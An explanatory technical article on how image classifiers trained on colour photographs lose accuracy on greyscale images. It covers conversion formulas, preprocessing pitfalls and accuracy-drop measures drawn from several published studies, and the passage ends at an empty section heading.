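# Greyscale robustness of image classifiers: how models trained on colour images respond when the colour is removed

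## What changes for a classifier when colour is removed

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "lemon", "fire engine" or "tabby cat". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose numerical settings are adjusted during training on thousands or millions of labelled photographs, nearly all of them in colour. In a greyscale image, each pixel has only a brightness value. A person still recognises the lemon or the cat, but a classifier trained on colour images may give a different answer. The measured loss of accuracy can be slight or severe. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) reports an average fall of 4.81% for three networks that sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) reports that a network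 trained on 200 bird species fell from 61.39% correct in colour to 12.40% in greyscale.

### From pixels to class scores

The network receives a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Each number gives the strength of that colour at one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the network's entire input is 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers.

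The first layer slides small filters, which are blocks of weights, over the grids. The standard version of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that Singh and colleagues used, has 64 filters in its first layer, each seven pixels wide, seven high and three channels deep. At every position, the network multiplies a filter's 147 weights by the 147 numbers underneath and adds up the products. A large total means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, which might be a vertical edge, a fine grating or a boundary between red and green. Each filter produces a new grid of totals, which the next layer treats as one of its channels. After many such layers, with simple non-linear steps between them, the totals depend on large, specific patterns such as a beak, a wheel or a patch of fur. Vision transformers, the main alternative design, cut the picture into square patches and multiply each patch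 by learned weights, so they also begin with weighted sums over the three channels.

A greyscale file has one channel, but a colour network takes three. The usual fix, which both research groups used, is to copy the single channel into all three. The network then runs without error, although two thirds of its input is repetition. Suppose a filter has weights a, b and c for red, green and blue at some pixel. A colour pixel contributes aR + bG + cB to the filter's total. A grey pixel of brightness Y contributes aY + bY + cY, or (a + b + c)Y, so only the sum of the three weights matters.

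A filter that subtracts green from red, with weights 1, −1 and 0, gives 160 on a strawberry pixel with the values 200, 40 and 50. Standard conversion turns that pixel into a grey of about 89, and the filter then gives 89 − 89 = 0. In practice the result is a small number and not exactly zero, because most software rescales each channel by slightly different constants before the first layer. A filter whose weights have the same sign in every channel picks out edges between light and dark, and works much as before. The later layers therefore receive some inputs at the usual strength and others at almost nothing. In colour photographs that combination occurs over white walls and grey roads, but seldom over the whole picture.

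The final layer computes one more weighted sum for each class, and the result is the class score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that for class k

p(k) = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes.

A model with three classes might give a picture of a lemon the scores 4 for lemon, 2 for lime and 1 for potato. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If removing the colour lowers the lemon score from 4 to 3, the prediction stays right but the confidence drops to 67%, which a count of correct answers would not show. If the lemon score drops to 1.5, the prediction becomes lime, at 51%. Because the probabilities always add up to 100%, a plain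 classifier cannot indicate that a picture is unlike anything in its training set.

### Greyscale as a distribution shift

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights step by step so that the correct class of each training photograph gets a higher probability. This does not directly constrain the model's output for kinds of picture missing from the training set. A distribution shift occurs when the test images differ systematically from the training images, so that the two sets of images and labels are samples from different probability distributions.

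Greyscale conversion isolates one change much better than most shifts do. A new camera alters sharpness, noise and colour balance at once, and a move from photographs to drawings changes outlines, surfaces and backgrounds. With greyscale, the tester can pair every colour photograph with its own grey version, which has the same object, pose, background and label, so any difference between the two predictions comes from the conversion. The conversion preserves outlines and texture (the pattern of light and dark across a surface), except where two adjacent colours convert to the same grey and the boundary between them disappears.

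Singh and colleagues measured how much greyscale conversion changes the distribution of pixel values. For each training image and each channel, they compared the histograms before and after conversion using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Across six datasets, the divergence from the originals was 0.04 to 0.10 for greyscale versions and 0.27 to 0.34 for photographic negatives, so greyscale is a mild change by this measure. But a small divergence is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose, because the calculation treats each channel separately. It doesn't detect that the three channels have become identical, which is the change that stops a red-minus-green filter from responding.

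Models trained on colour images also receive greyscale ones in ordinary use. A library that uses a classifier to tag its archive photographs will give it decades of black-and-white prints. Many security and wildlife cameras switch to infrared light after dark and record only brightness. Office scanners often save pages in greyscale, including any photographs on them. X-ray images have no colour, and developers commonly build medical classifiers by further training a network first trained on colour photographs.

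These inputs also differ from converted colour photographs in other ways. Leaves come out pale in infrared images because they reflect infrared strongly. An X-ray records how much radiation passed through the body, so it has no colour version for comparison. Old prints add grain and blur. These losses can add up even for people. In *Color Improves Object Recognition in Normal and Low Vision* (Wurm, Legge and colleagues, 1993), volunteers named pictures of food with no time limit, and errors rose from 3% for sharp colour pictures to 31% for blurred greyscale ones. A test on converted photographs isolates the effect of colour, so it may understate the trouble a model will have with real archive or night-time images.

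### Which objects people recognise by colour

Psychologists debated what colour contributes to recognition well before anyone tested neural networks for it. Some held that people identify objects from their edges alone. Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju supported this view with a 1988 experiment that timed people naming objects in colour photographs and simple line drawings. Wurm and colleagues report that the times showed no systematic difference. Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, report that colour did not help even with the objects that Biederman and Ju had classed as having a characteristic colour. The design leaves room for doubt because 25 of the 29 objects were man-made, including cameras and hairdryers, and because line drawings have clean edges that photographs lack, which may have cancelled out any help from colour.

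Tanaka and Presnell suspected that the choice of objects explained the null result. They asked 30 students to help measure colour diagnosticity, the degree to which a colour is associated with a particular object. The students had ten seconds to list three visible features of each of 48 named objects, and afterwards wrote down each object's typical colour. An object counted as highly diagnostic if it was among the twelve for which students most often listed a colour first, and if at least 80% of them agreed on its typical colour. Lemon, carrot, banana and fire engine met both criteria. Every student gave brown as the typical colour of a table, but table did not qualify because none listed brown first, presumably because brown does little to tell a table from a chair or a sofa.

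In a later experiment, 30 other students read a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to confirm or reject the match. For objects with a diagnostic colour, they took 612 milliseconds on average when the colour was right, 667 when the picture was grey and 718 when the colour was wrong, such as a blue banana. For objects without a diagnostic colour, among them a chair, a lamp and a saw, the averages were 630, 635 and 662 milliseconds, with no reliable difference. Tanaka and Presnell had chosen the two sets so that people recognised them about equally fast in grey, so less distinctive shapes are unlikely to explain why colour mattered more for the diagnostic objects.

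The pattern is less consistent for individual objects. Only carrot, corn and lemon were recognised faster in colour across the experiments, and most of the colour-diagnostic objects were natural while most of the others were artefacts, so the effects of the two properties are hard to separate. Wurm and colleagues had found that colour helped with food in general, with average naming times of 795 milliseconds in colour and 876 in grey, but the size of the benefit did not depend on how diagnostic each food's colour was. *The role of color in object recognition*, a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 1,535 participants, mostly supports the importance of diagnosticity. It reports a colour advantage of 0.43 standard deviations for colour-diagnostic objects and a marginal 0.18 for the rest. Colour therefore clearly helps people recognise lemons, but probably helps only a little with man-made objects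 such as aeroplanes, the example that Singh and colleagues use.

How much colour helps to identify a class depends on the alternatives. Tanaka, Weiskopf and Williams (2001) point out that yellow separates lemons from limes but is hardly needed to separate lemons from pineapples. Wurm and colleagues had earlier quantified this idea by asking nine people to judge how likely each of 20 foods was, given only the main colour in a hidden photograph. With no clue, the uncertainty among 20 equally likely foods is 4.32 bits, where each bit is one halving of the possibilities. Knowing the colour reduced it to 2.68 bits on average. Purple left about two candidates and green about twelve. Apple was the least colour-diagnostic food, since apples may be red, green or yellow and many other foods share those colours. Similarly, a class with a typical colour that helps to identify it may stop being colour-diagnostic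 when a developer changes the other labels.

Removing colour mainly slows people down. In the key-press experiment, their errors rose only from 2% with correct colour to 3% in grey. Geirhos and colleagues allowed less time, flashing each photograph for 200 milliseconds, and still found that human accuracy fell by only 1.88% in greyscale. The difference was not statistically significant, though with only three observers the test could have missed a modest effect. A standard network performs the same computation on every image and takes equally long over each, as Singh and colleagues note, so removing colour can affect only its scores, through a wrong class or a changed confidence.

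### Two explanations for a loss

A drop in accuracy on greyscale images has two possible causes. The image may no longer contain information that the task requires. If a lemon and a lime have the same outline, the same pitted skin and nearly the same brightness, no classifier can reliably tell them apart in grey, regardless of its training. Alternatively, the information may still be there, but in a form the model was not trained to use. A chair is still easy to recognise in greyscale, so a model that misclassifies one has probably come to depend on filter outputs that are now close to zero.

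The human experiments suggest which classes each cause is more likely to affect. Information loss should be largest among classes with similar shapes and different colours, such as bird species or fruit, and small among tools and furniture. A large drop in accuracy on tools and furniture would therefore suggest that unfamiliar input is the cause. This is a rough guide, because a network may use colour patterns that people ignore, such as the blue behind most photographs of aeroplanes. In 2020, Singh and colleagues left open whether networks depend more on colour for the same classes as people do. Both causes can also affect the same image. Separating them requires a second model trained on greyscale from the start, because accuracy on colour and greyscale pictures alone is not enough.

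## Making the greyscale test images

Greyscale test images must differ from the originals only in colour if a test is to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. Each pixel's three colour values can be converted to one brightness value in many ways, so an edge that is obvious in one greyscale version of a photograph may be missing from another.

### From three numbers to one

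The usual formula is a weighted sum called luma:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.

The weights come from BT.601, a 1982 standard for digital television that the International Telecommunication Union still maintains (ITU, 2011). Green has the largest weight because human vision is most sensitive to it. The weights add up to 1, so a pixel that is already grey keeps its value. BT.709, the later standard for high-definition television, uses weights of 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722. The plain average gives each channel a weight of one third.

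HSV describes a colour by its hue, its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value, which is the largest of the red, green and blue channels. Setting the saturation to zero copies that largest channel into the other two. In HLS, a related system, setting the saturation to zero changes all three channels to the midpoint between the largest and the smallest.

Suppose a photograph has a red berry with pixel values (200, 30, 30) in front of a green leaf with values (30, 117, 30).

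| Conversion | Red pixel | Green pixel |
|---|---|---|
| BT.601 luma | 81 | 81 |
| BT.709 luma | 66 | 92 |
| Plain average | 87 | 59 |
| HLS lightness | 115 | 74 |
| HSV value | 200 | 117 |

Under BT.601 the berry and the leaf become the same grey. Under BT.709 the berry is darker than the leaf, and under the other three conversions it is lighter. HSV desaturation can also remove contrast. It converts both pure red (255, 0, 0) and white to 255, so white lettering on a pure red sign would vanish, while BT.601 converts the same red to a dark 76. Such exact matches seem uncommon in ordinary photographs, since a 2026 measurement put the edge and fine-detail scores of greyscale images at about 0.995 of the originals.

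Most common software uses BT.601. Pillow, the standard Python imaging library, uses these weights for its greyscale mode, according to *def convert()*, and OpenCV uses them in its RGB-to-grey function, according to *Color conversions*. The R version of torchvision, the image library that accompanies PyTorch, uses 0.2989 as the first weight, according to *transform_rgb_to_grayscale*. *Decolorization with Warmth–Coolness Adjustment in an Opponent and Complementary Color System* (2025) reports that MATLAB and Photoshop also use BT.601. The main exception among Python libraries is scikit-image, whose weights of 0.2125, 0.7154 and 0.0721 match an early edition of BT.709. JPEG files also use the BT.601 formula to separate brightness from colour, so converting a JPEG photograph with BT.601 roughly amounts to keeping its brightness plane and discarding the two colour planes.

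### What gamma encoding changes

Cameras compress the brightness scale to leave more of the available values for dark tones. This gamma encoding means the numbers in an image file are not proportional to the light that reached the camera. On the BT.601 curve, a surface that reflects half of the maximum light gets about 71% of the maximum signal. Imatest, which makes camera-testing software, uses "luminance" for a weighted sum of the linear, uncompressed values and "luma" for the same sum over gamma-encoded values. Pillow, OpenCV and MATLAB all take the shortcut of weighting the encoded values directly, according to e2eml.school's tutorial on greyscale conversion. The tutorial describes the results as a little darker than the full calculation, especially in mid-range reds, but good enough for most purposes.

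The berry and the leaf show how much the order of operations can matter. The full calculation undoes the gamma encoding, applies the BT.709 weights to the linear values and encodes the result again. With the sRGB curve, which most photographs on the web follow, it turns the red pixel into 102 and the green one into 101, because the two surfaces have almost the same luminance. BT.601 luma makes both too dark but correctly leaves the border between them nearly invisible in grey. The gap of 26 levels under BT.709 luma appears only because the shortcut skips the decoding step.

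Perceptual accuracy is secondary when testing a classifier. BT.601 luma, computed on the encoded values, is the sensible default mainly because so much software produces it, which makes results comparable.

### Does the choice affect recognition?

Kanan and Cottrell (2012), in *Color-to-Grayscale*, tested the common assumption that the conversion method makes little difference by comparing thirteen methods on faces, textures and two collections of objects. Their system predates the spread of deep networks. It summarised small patches of each image with one of four hand-designed descriptors, such as SIFT, which records the directions of local edges. To classify a new image, it matched each patch to the closest training patch in each class, summed the distances for each class and chose the class with the smallest total. This procedure learns no weights, so it cannot compensate for a poor conversion.

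The choice of greyscale conversion method mattered on all four datasets. Averaging the gamma-encoded channels ranked best overall, though not significantly better than averaging the linear channels and then gamma-encoding the result. HSV value ranked last. Kanan and Cottrell had expected it to do badly under changing light, because it is the maximum of the three channels, so a brightness change in one channel can alter it as much as a change in all three. Weighted sums modelled on human brightness perception helped only with textures. Gamma-encoded versions generally did better than linear ones.

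The choice of conversion method mattered most for the face dataset, where the system had one training image per person and the lighting varied a great deal, and least for Caltech 101, where it had 15 training images per category and the lighting was steadier. Kanan and Cottrell suggest that a system with enough varied training data can learn to ignore differences that would affect a system trained on less. On that reasoning, the choice should matter less for modern networks, which are usually trained on more data.

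The choice of greyscale conversion still affects results, and how much it does so depends on the network as well as the images. Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, trained deep networks on several greyscale versions of stained tissue images. In one test, the networks learned to detect prostate cancer on slides from one medical centre and then classified slides from another. For a VGG19 network, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cancers and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.52 to 0.76 depending on the conversion. For a Swin transformer, it stayed between 0.75 and 0.78.

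Srisermphoak and colleagues also obtained different scores with the OpenCV and PyTorch versions of the same luma formula, and attribute the gap to low-level implementation details. They may be right, but the two libraries' outputs should differ by little more than rounding. Each score came from a separately trained network, so chance differences between training runs could produce a gap of similar size.

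Both experiments trained and tested each system on the same greyscale conversion, so neither measured how much the choice of conversion affects the accuracy drop of a colour-trained model. Repeating the test with a second conversion is a simple way to check this. *Crystal or jelly* (2022), which studied how people judge translucent materials, did this with human observers. A new group of 20 repeated two of the tasks with images from a contrast-preserving conversion. For a classifier, BT.601 and the plain average make a useful pair because they treat reds and greens so differently. If the accuracy drop is much larger under one of them, part of that drop comes from the conversion rather than the absence of colour.

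### From grey values to network input

Copying the grey channel into all three turns grey 81 into (81, 81, 81). Most pipelines then normalise the values. They divide by 255, subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, with separate constants for each channel. The usual constants describe ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs on which developers train many classifiers. The means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Grey 81 is 0.318 on the scale from 0 to 1, so its red value becomes

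(0.318 − 0.485) / 0.229 = −0.73,

and the whole pixel becomes about (−0.73, −0.62, −0.39). The three channels were equal in the file, but they are no longer equal inside the model.

The red-minus-green filter therefore gives −0.11 on this pixel, compared with 2.82 on the original berry pixel. Pixels of the same grey in colour photographs produce the same small remainder, so correcting it would be a mistake. If a tester normalised the single channel with the red constants and then copied it, the network would receive (−0.73, −0.73, −0.73), which corresponds to a brownish pixel of about (81, 75, 62) in an ordinary photograph. Some models use 0.5 for every mean and standard deviation, which keeps equal channels equal. The constants have to match those used in the model's training.

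### Faults that imitate a loss

A mistake that affects only the grey images lowers their accuracy and looks like dependence on colour. One such mistake is swapping the channel order, which is easy to do with OpenCV because its default order is blue, green, red, according to the function description on Tabnine. If the conversion expects red first, it gives the red weight to blue and the blue weight to red. The image still looks like a plausible black-and-white photograph, but with dark reds and pale blues. The error can be detected from the berry and leaf pixels, which should both be 81 under BT.601 luma. With the channels swapped, the berry comes out as 49 and the leaf stays at 81. If the colour images are the ones that reach the network in the wrong order, colour accuracy falls below the model's published figure while correctly made grey copies are unaffected, so the measured drop is too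 small.

Normalising twice does more damage. This happens when a script normalises the grey images and then passes them to a model that has its own normalisation step. A grey value of 81 becomes about (−5.3, −4.8, −3.5), whereas correctly normalised values stay between −2.12 and 2.64. Accuracy can fall almost to chance, often with most predictions falling in a few classes. Printing the smallest and largest input values is enough to find the fault.

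Feeding one channel to a three-channel network usually causes a harmless error, but workarounds for it can cause problems. Filling the missing channels with zeros produces a dark red picture. Copying the original red channel three times gives the berry a value of 200 and the leaf 30, which is like photographing them through a red filter rather than computing their luma. Replacing the first layer with an untrained one-channel layer gives the rest of the network almost random input, so accuracy collapses even on images that had hardly any colour to begin with.

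Recompression is harder to notice. If the tester saves the grey copies as new JPEG files but reads the colour originals directly, only the grey images are compressed a second time. This lossy compression degrades fine texture, so the accuracy drop depends partly on the JPEG quality setting, when it should reflect only the removal of colour. Converting the images in memory or saving them in a lossless format avoids the problem. If the tester has to save new JPEG files, the colour images should be resaved at the same quality.

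Comparing the network's scores before and after conversion on pictures that were already black and white catches most of these errors. Large photograph collections usually contain some of these pictures, and luma conversion leaves them unchanged, so the scores should agree to within rounding. This check doesn't detect a swapped channel order, because equal channels look the same in any order, so the berry and leaf pixels are still needed.

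### Companion tests

Converting an image to greyscale removes all colour at once. Three other manipulations help show which aspect of colour the model was using, but each also affects brightness, so testers need to control for this.

Partial desaturation moves each pixel part of the way towards grey. With a setting s between 0 and 1, the new red value is sR + (1 − s)Y, and the same rule applies to green and blue. At s = 0.5 the berry pixel becomes (141, 56, 56), and its luma is still 81. Running the model at several settings shows whether its accuracy falls as soon as colours become less vivid or only once the colour has gone completely. *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology* (2026) cites large benchmarks that systematically remove saturation or whole channels. Halving the saturation in HSV instead changes the berry pixel to (200, 115, 115) and raises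 its luma to 140, so a change in accuracy could come from either the weaker colour or the extra brightness.

A channel swap keeps the three grids of numbers but assigns them to the wrong colours. In Singh and colleagues' version, the red channel receives the green values, the green channel the blue values and the blue channel the red values, so the berry turns blue and the leaf turns red. The test therefore separates the effect of wrong colour from that of missing colour, like the blue banana in the human experiments. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, pair greyscale with a channel shuffle for this reason. They say that greyscale removes colour cues entirely, while shuffling disrupts the correlations between colours without altering intensity. That holds if intensity means the plain average of the channels, but luma does change.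 Under Singh and colleagues' swap, it falls from 81 to 49 for the berry and from 81 to 56 for the leaf. A good control is to convert the swapped image to greyscale and test that too. If accuracy on it matches accuracy on the ordinary greyscale image, the altered brightness probably did not cause any further loss under the swap.

Hue rotation turns every colour in the image by the same angle around the colour circle and leaves greys unchanged. In HSV, a turn of 60 degrees makes the red berry yellow, and a turn of 120 degrees makes it green. The channel swap that Singh and colleagues used is exactly the same as a turn of 240 degrees, but rotation also allows the angles in between. It can show whether a model tolerates small shifts, such as those from a camera's colour balance, and fails only when colours become implausible. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, rotated the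 hue of whole images and found that a standard network's accuracy fell sharply at certain angles.

HSV rotation also changes brightness, because it preserves the largest channel and not luma. The yellow berry (200, 200, 30) has a luma of 181, more than twice that of the original. Rotating the two colour components that JPEG stores beside luma would hold brightness constant, but vivid colours can then leave the range that a file can represent. A half-turn would give the original berry a red value of −38, which the software has to clip to zero. OpenCV stores hue in ordinary 8-bit images as half the angle, from 0 to 180, so adding 120 to the stored number turns the colours by 240 degrees.

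## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

To measure the loss, researchers run the model on matching colour and greyscale test sets and count the correct answers in each. Published losses range from almost nothing to more than four fifths of a model's accuracy. Most of that range comes from differences in labels, test images and training data, but the way researchers score and summarise the answers also affects the result.

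### Accuracy drop and retained accuracy

The accuracy drop is the colour accuracy minus the greyscale accuracy, in percentage points. Retained accuracy is the greyscale accuracy divided by the colour accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, meaning from random starting weights, on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as ship, horse and truck. The network classified 70.30% of the test images correctly in colour and 64.13% in greyscale, so

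accuracy drop = 70.30 − 64.13 = 6.17 points

retained accuracy = 64.13 / 70.30 = 0.912.

For the 200 bird species in CUB-200, accuracy falls from 61.39% to 12.40% when the colour is removed. This is a drop of 48.99 points and a retained accuracy of 0.202.

Neither measure allows for lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among C equally common classes is right 1/C of the time, so a ten-class model could lose everything it had learned and still score 10%. Burgert and colleagues correct for this when they compare datasets, by subtracting the chance level from both scores:

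chance-corrected retained accuracy = (greyscale accuracy − 1/C) / (colour accuracy − 1/C).

Subtracting chance accuracy from both the greyscale and colour accuracies before dividing gives 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing in greyscale. The result is (64.13 − 10) / (70.30 − 10) = 0.898 for STL-10 and (12.40 − 0.5) / (61.39 − 0.5) = 0.195 for the birds. The correction changes little in these two cases, but it matters a great deal when there are few classes. A two-class model that falls from 90% to 60% retains 0.67 of its accuracy before the correction and 0.25 after it.

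The chance level is 1/C only if the classes are equally common. If 70% of the test images belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class scores 70%. Averaging the per-class accuracies brings the chance level back to 1/C. For example, a network that Burgert and colleagues trained on skin-lesion images scored 79% over all images but 54% when every class counted equally.

The table gives all three measures for the six datasets on which Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch.

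| Dataset | Classes | Colour (%) | Greyscale (%) | Drop (points) | Retained | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10 | 70.30 | 64.13 | 6.17 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 68.61 | 47.75 | 20.86 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 59.10 | 29.90 | 29.20 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 40.88 | 19.40 | 21.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| CUB-200 birds | 200 | 61.39 | 12.40 | 48.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
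| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 92.03 | 16.88 | 75.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The Tiny ImageNet row is based on the assumption that Singh and colleagues mislabelled Tiny ImageNet as STL-10 in some of their results. Under three of the four training methods, they list STL-10 twice, with very different scores, and never list Tiny ImageNet. The duplicate label is almost certainly a mistake, because the corresponding row under the fourth method is labelled Tiny ImageNet and has a similar colour score.

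Accuracy falls by about 21 points on both Pets and Tiny ImageNet. The pet classifier kept 70% of its colour accuracy, but the Tiny ImageNet classifier kept only 47% because it started from a much lower accuracy. Retained accuracy is therefore better for comparing models or datasets that start from different levels. But it can make a loss look trivial when the model is very accurate. For example, a fall from 98% to 94% retains 96% of the accuracy but triples the number of errors. Readers can calculate whichever measure they need if a paper reports the colour accuracy, the greyscale accuracy and the number of classes.

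### People and networks on 16 everyday categories

Comparing networks fairly with people requires labels that people use without special training. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, and few people could name them all. Geirhos and colleagues therefore grouped some classes into 16 broad categories, such as dog, car, chair and bottle, and converted each network's answer into one of these.

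The networks lost 4.81 points on average, but their individual drops varied widely. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular for image recognition, lost 7.72 points. Two designs from 2014, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, lost 3.79 and 2.90. The three human observers lost 1.88 points on average, with individual drops of 0.47, 1.25 and 3.91, so one of them lost more than GoogLeNet did. The test photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned from the same pictures in colour. That may have raised their colour scores more than their greyscale scores and enlarged the drop.

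Burgert and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with 20 people, 12 types of network and 800 photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories. Each person saw a given photograph in only one version, which was in colour, in greyscale, or with its shapes or texture disrupted. The photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person then clicked on a category name or a "not clear" button. In greyscale, people kept 99.9% of their accuracy in colour. The table shows the results for people and six networks. The greyscale accuracy and the drop are calculated from the published figures.

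| | Colour (%) | Retained | Greyscale (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9 | 0.999 | 96.8 | 0.1 |
| EfficientNet | 85.6 | 0.987 | 84.5 | 1.1 |
| CLIP | 93.6 | 0.984 | 92.1 | 1.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0 | 0.969 | 91.1 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1 | 0.948 | 88.3 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 95.4 | 0.924 | 88.1 | 7.3 |
| MobileNetV3 | 88.1 | 0.859 | 75.7 | 12.4 |

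CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, ConvNeXtV2 is a 2023 update of the filter-based design, and MobileNetV3 is a small network meant for phones. EfficientNet has the highest retained accuracy of all 12 networks, but its greyscale accuracy is lower than that of either ResNet-50. Someone choosing a classifier for a black-and-white archive would do better with the plain ResNet-50, despite its larger drop in accuracy.

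The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design, but the modern one was trained for longer and on more heavily altered images. They are almost equally accurate in greyscale, at 88.1% and 88.3%, and the modern version retains more of its accuracy mainly because it scores lower in colour. Its higher retained accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a better training recipe improves recognition without colour.

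Part of the networks' apparent loss of accuracy comes from a strict scoring rule. Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in a category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5. If a network gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.48 for "dog" and less than 0.2 for every other category, this rule marks it wrong, so some losses of confidence count as errors. When they instead used the usual rule, which accepts the category with the highest probability, retained accuracy rose from 0.924 to 0.944 for the plain ResNet-50, from 0.948 to 0.965 for the modern one and from 0.969 to 0.984 for ConvNeXtV2. The threshold accounted for between a quarter and a half of the apparent loss. The two versions of ResNet-50 still tied in greyscale, at about 91%.

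Other networks also seem to lose little accuracy on these categories. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) studied how visual noise affects recognition, using greyscale images with the contrast reduced to 20%. Before adding noise, they tested 88 existing networks on these images. They describe the change from colour to greyscale to low-contrast greyscale as "very small" and show it in a graph without giving figures.

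That description covers only 76 of the networks. Subramanian and colleagues left out the other 12 because they scored below 50% on the low-contrast greyscale images. AlexNet, which had the largest drop in the test by Geirhos and colleagues, was one of the 12. Leaving out the weakest performers makes networks look more robust than they are, although the low contrast may have hurt those 12 more than the missing colour did. Preprocessing had a much larger effect. Without the usual normalisation, only 20 of the 76 networks exceeded 50% on images with no noise.

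Researchers also convert ImageNet's classes into broad categories in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues used the category of the single most probable class, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities in each category, and Subramanian and colleagues averaged them. Suppose a network spreads a probability of 0.80 evenly over 100 dog breeds and 0.04 evenly over four kinds of bear. Adding gives "dog", but averaging gives "bear", by 0.01 to 0.008. Such cases are probably rare in clear photographs. They could become more common in greyscale if a network recognises a dog but becomes unsure of the breed. Comparing drops of one or two points between these experiments is therefore risky.

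### Finer labels and harder photographs

The loss is larger when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are possible answers. In September 2026, Kihara and colleagues reported that the accuracy of a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet fell from 73.9% in colour to 62.4% in greyscale on the standard validation images, which were not used in training. The drop is 11.5 points, and the retained accuracy is 0.844 with or without the correction for chance.

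Many mistakes that count as errors with narrow labels don't count with broad ones. Suppose a network gives a colour photograph of a golden retriever probabilities of 60% for golden retriever, 20% for Labrador, 10% for other dogs and 10% for everything else. In greyscale, golden retriever falls to 30% and Labrador rises to 45%, while other dogs stay at 10%. The network's answer is now wrong if it has to choose among 1,000 classes. With only 16 categories, the answer is still right because the probabilities for dogs add up to 85%, so the test records no loss.

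The measured loss also depends on which photographs are tested. Burgert and colleagues mostly used the images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently in colour, adding others by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens because those classes had too few. If removing colour cuts the right class's lead over its nearest rival by two points of class score, the model will still classify a photograph correctly if the lead was five points, but not if it was one. A test using photographs with large leads will therefore miss many of the errors that occur on ordinary ones.

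Choosing images by one network's confidence can also distort the comparison between networks. The plain ResNet-50 had the highest colour accuracy of the 12, ahead of newer designs that usually beat it on ImageNet as a whole. The selection probably favoured it, because a network of the same type did well on the chosen photographs. Some of these photographs may have been easy for that type of network because of their colours, which would inflate the ResNet-50's colour score and exaggerate its drop.

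Both effects help explain why Burgert and colleagues measured a smaller loss than Kihara and colleagues for networks trained on the same collection. Geirhos and colleagues' experiment suggests that broad labels account for much of the difference. They excluded small, greyscale and unusually bright or dark photographs, then drew at random from the rest without regard to any network's confidence, and still found drops of only 3 to 8 points. Running one network on one set of photographs and scoring its answers with both sets of labels would show how much of the difference comes from the labels, with no extra computation.

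### How the training data affects the loss

The small networks that Singh and colleagues trained from scratch lost the most accuracy. They lost less on STL-10 and Pets, which have few classes, than on CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset, and Singh and colleagues suggested studying whether the number of classes matters. The number of classes does not seem to explain the losses on its own, although having more classes tends to mean that more of them resemble the correct one. Flowers and CIFAR-100 have almost the same number of classes, but the networks retained 0.18 of their accuracy on Flowers and 0.51 on CIFAR-100. The ResNet-34 that Kihara and colleagues tested had 1,000 classes and retained 0.84, more than any of Singh and colleagues' networks except the one for STL-10.

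The features that distinguish the classes seem to matter more. Many flowers have similar outlines but differently coloured petals, and many small birds differ mainly in their plumage. Cat and dog breeds are also narrow classes, but they differ in build, coat length and face shape, and many share coat colours. This may be why the pet classifier retained 0.70 while the bird classifier retained only 0.20.

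Retained accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was only 0.47, although it contains just 200 of ImageNet's classes and one would expect a smaller loss with fewer alternatives. The Tiny ImageNet experiment used pictures 64 pixels wide instead of the more usual 224, 100,000 training images instead of more than a million, and a network with 18 layers instead of 34. Details of shape and texture that could replace colour are blurred in small pictures, much as blur made greyscale food harder for people to name. CIFAR-100's pictures are even smaller, at 32 pixels wide.

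A shortage of training images is a likely factor in the losses on birds and flowers. The networks saw these pictures at 224 pixels, so picture size cannot explain the losses. Singh and colleagues had about 30 training photographs for each bird species and 60 for each flower. A network with so few examples may learn the typical colour of a species long before it learns the shape of a beak or a leaf. Results with pre-training, which means starting from a network already trained on a larger collection, support this explanation. Using ImageNet weights raised greyscale accuracy on the birds from 12.40% to 30.99%. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained from scratch on everyday photographs were more sensitive to the loss of colour than pre-trained ones.

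Training from scratch is not a problem in itself. The ResNet-34 also started from random weights, but it learned from more than a million varied photographs. A tester with a small, specialised dataset should expect a loss closer to the bird and flower losses than to the ImageNet figure, especially if colour distinguishes the classes.

### Network design and size

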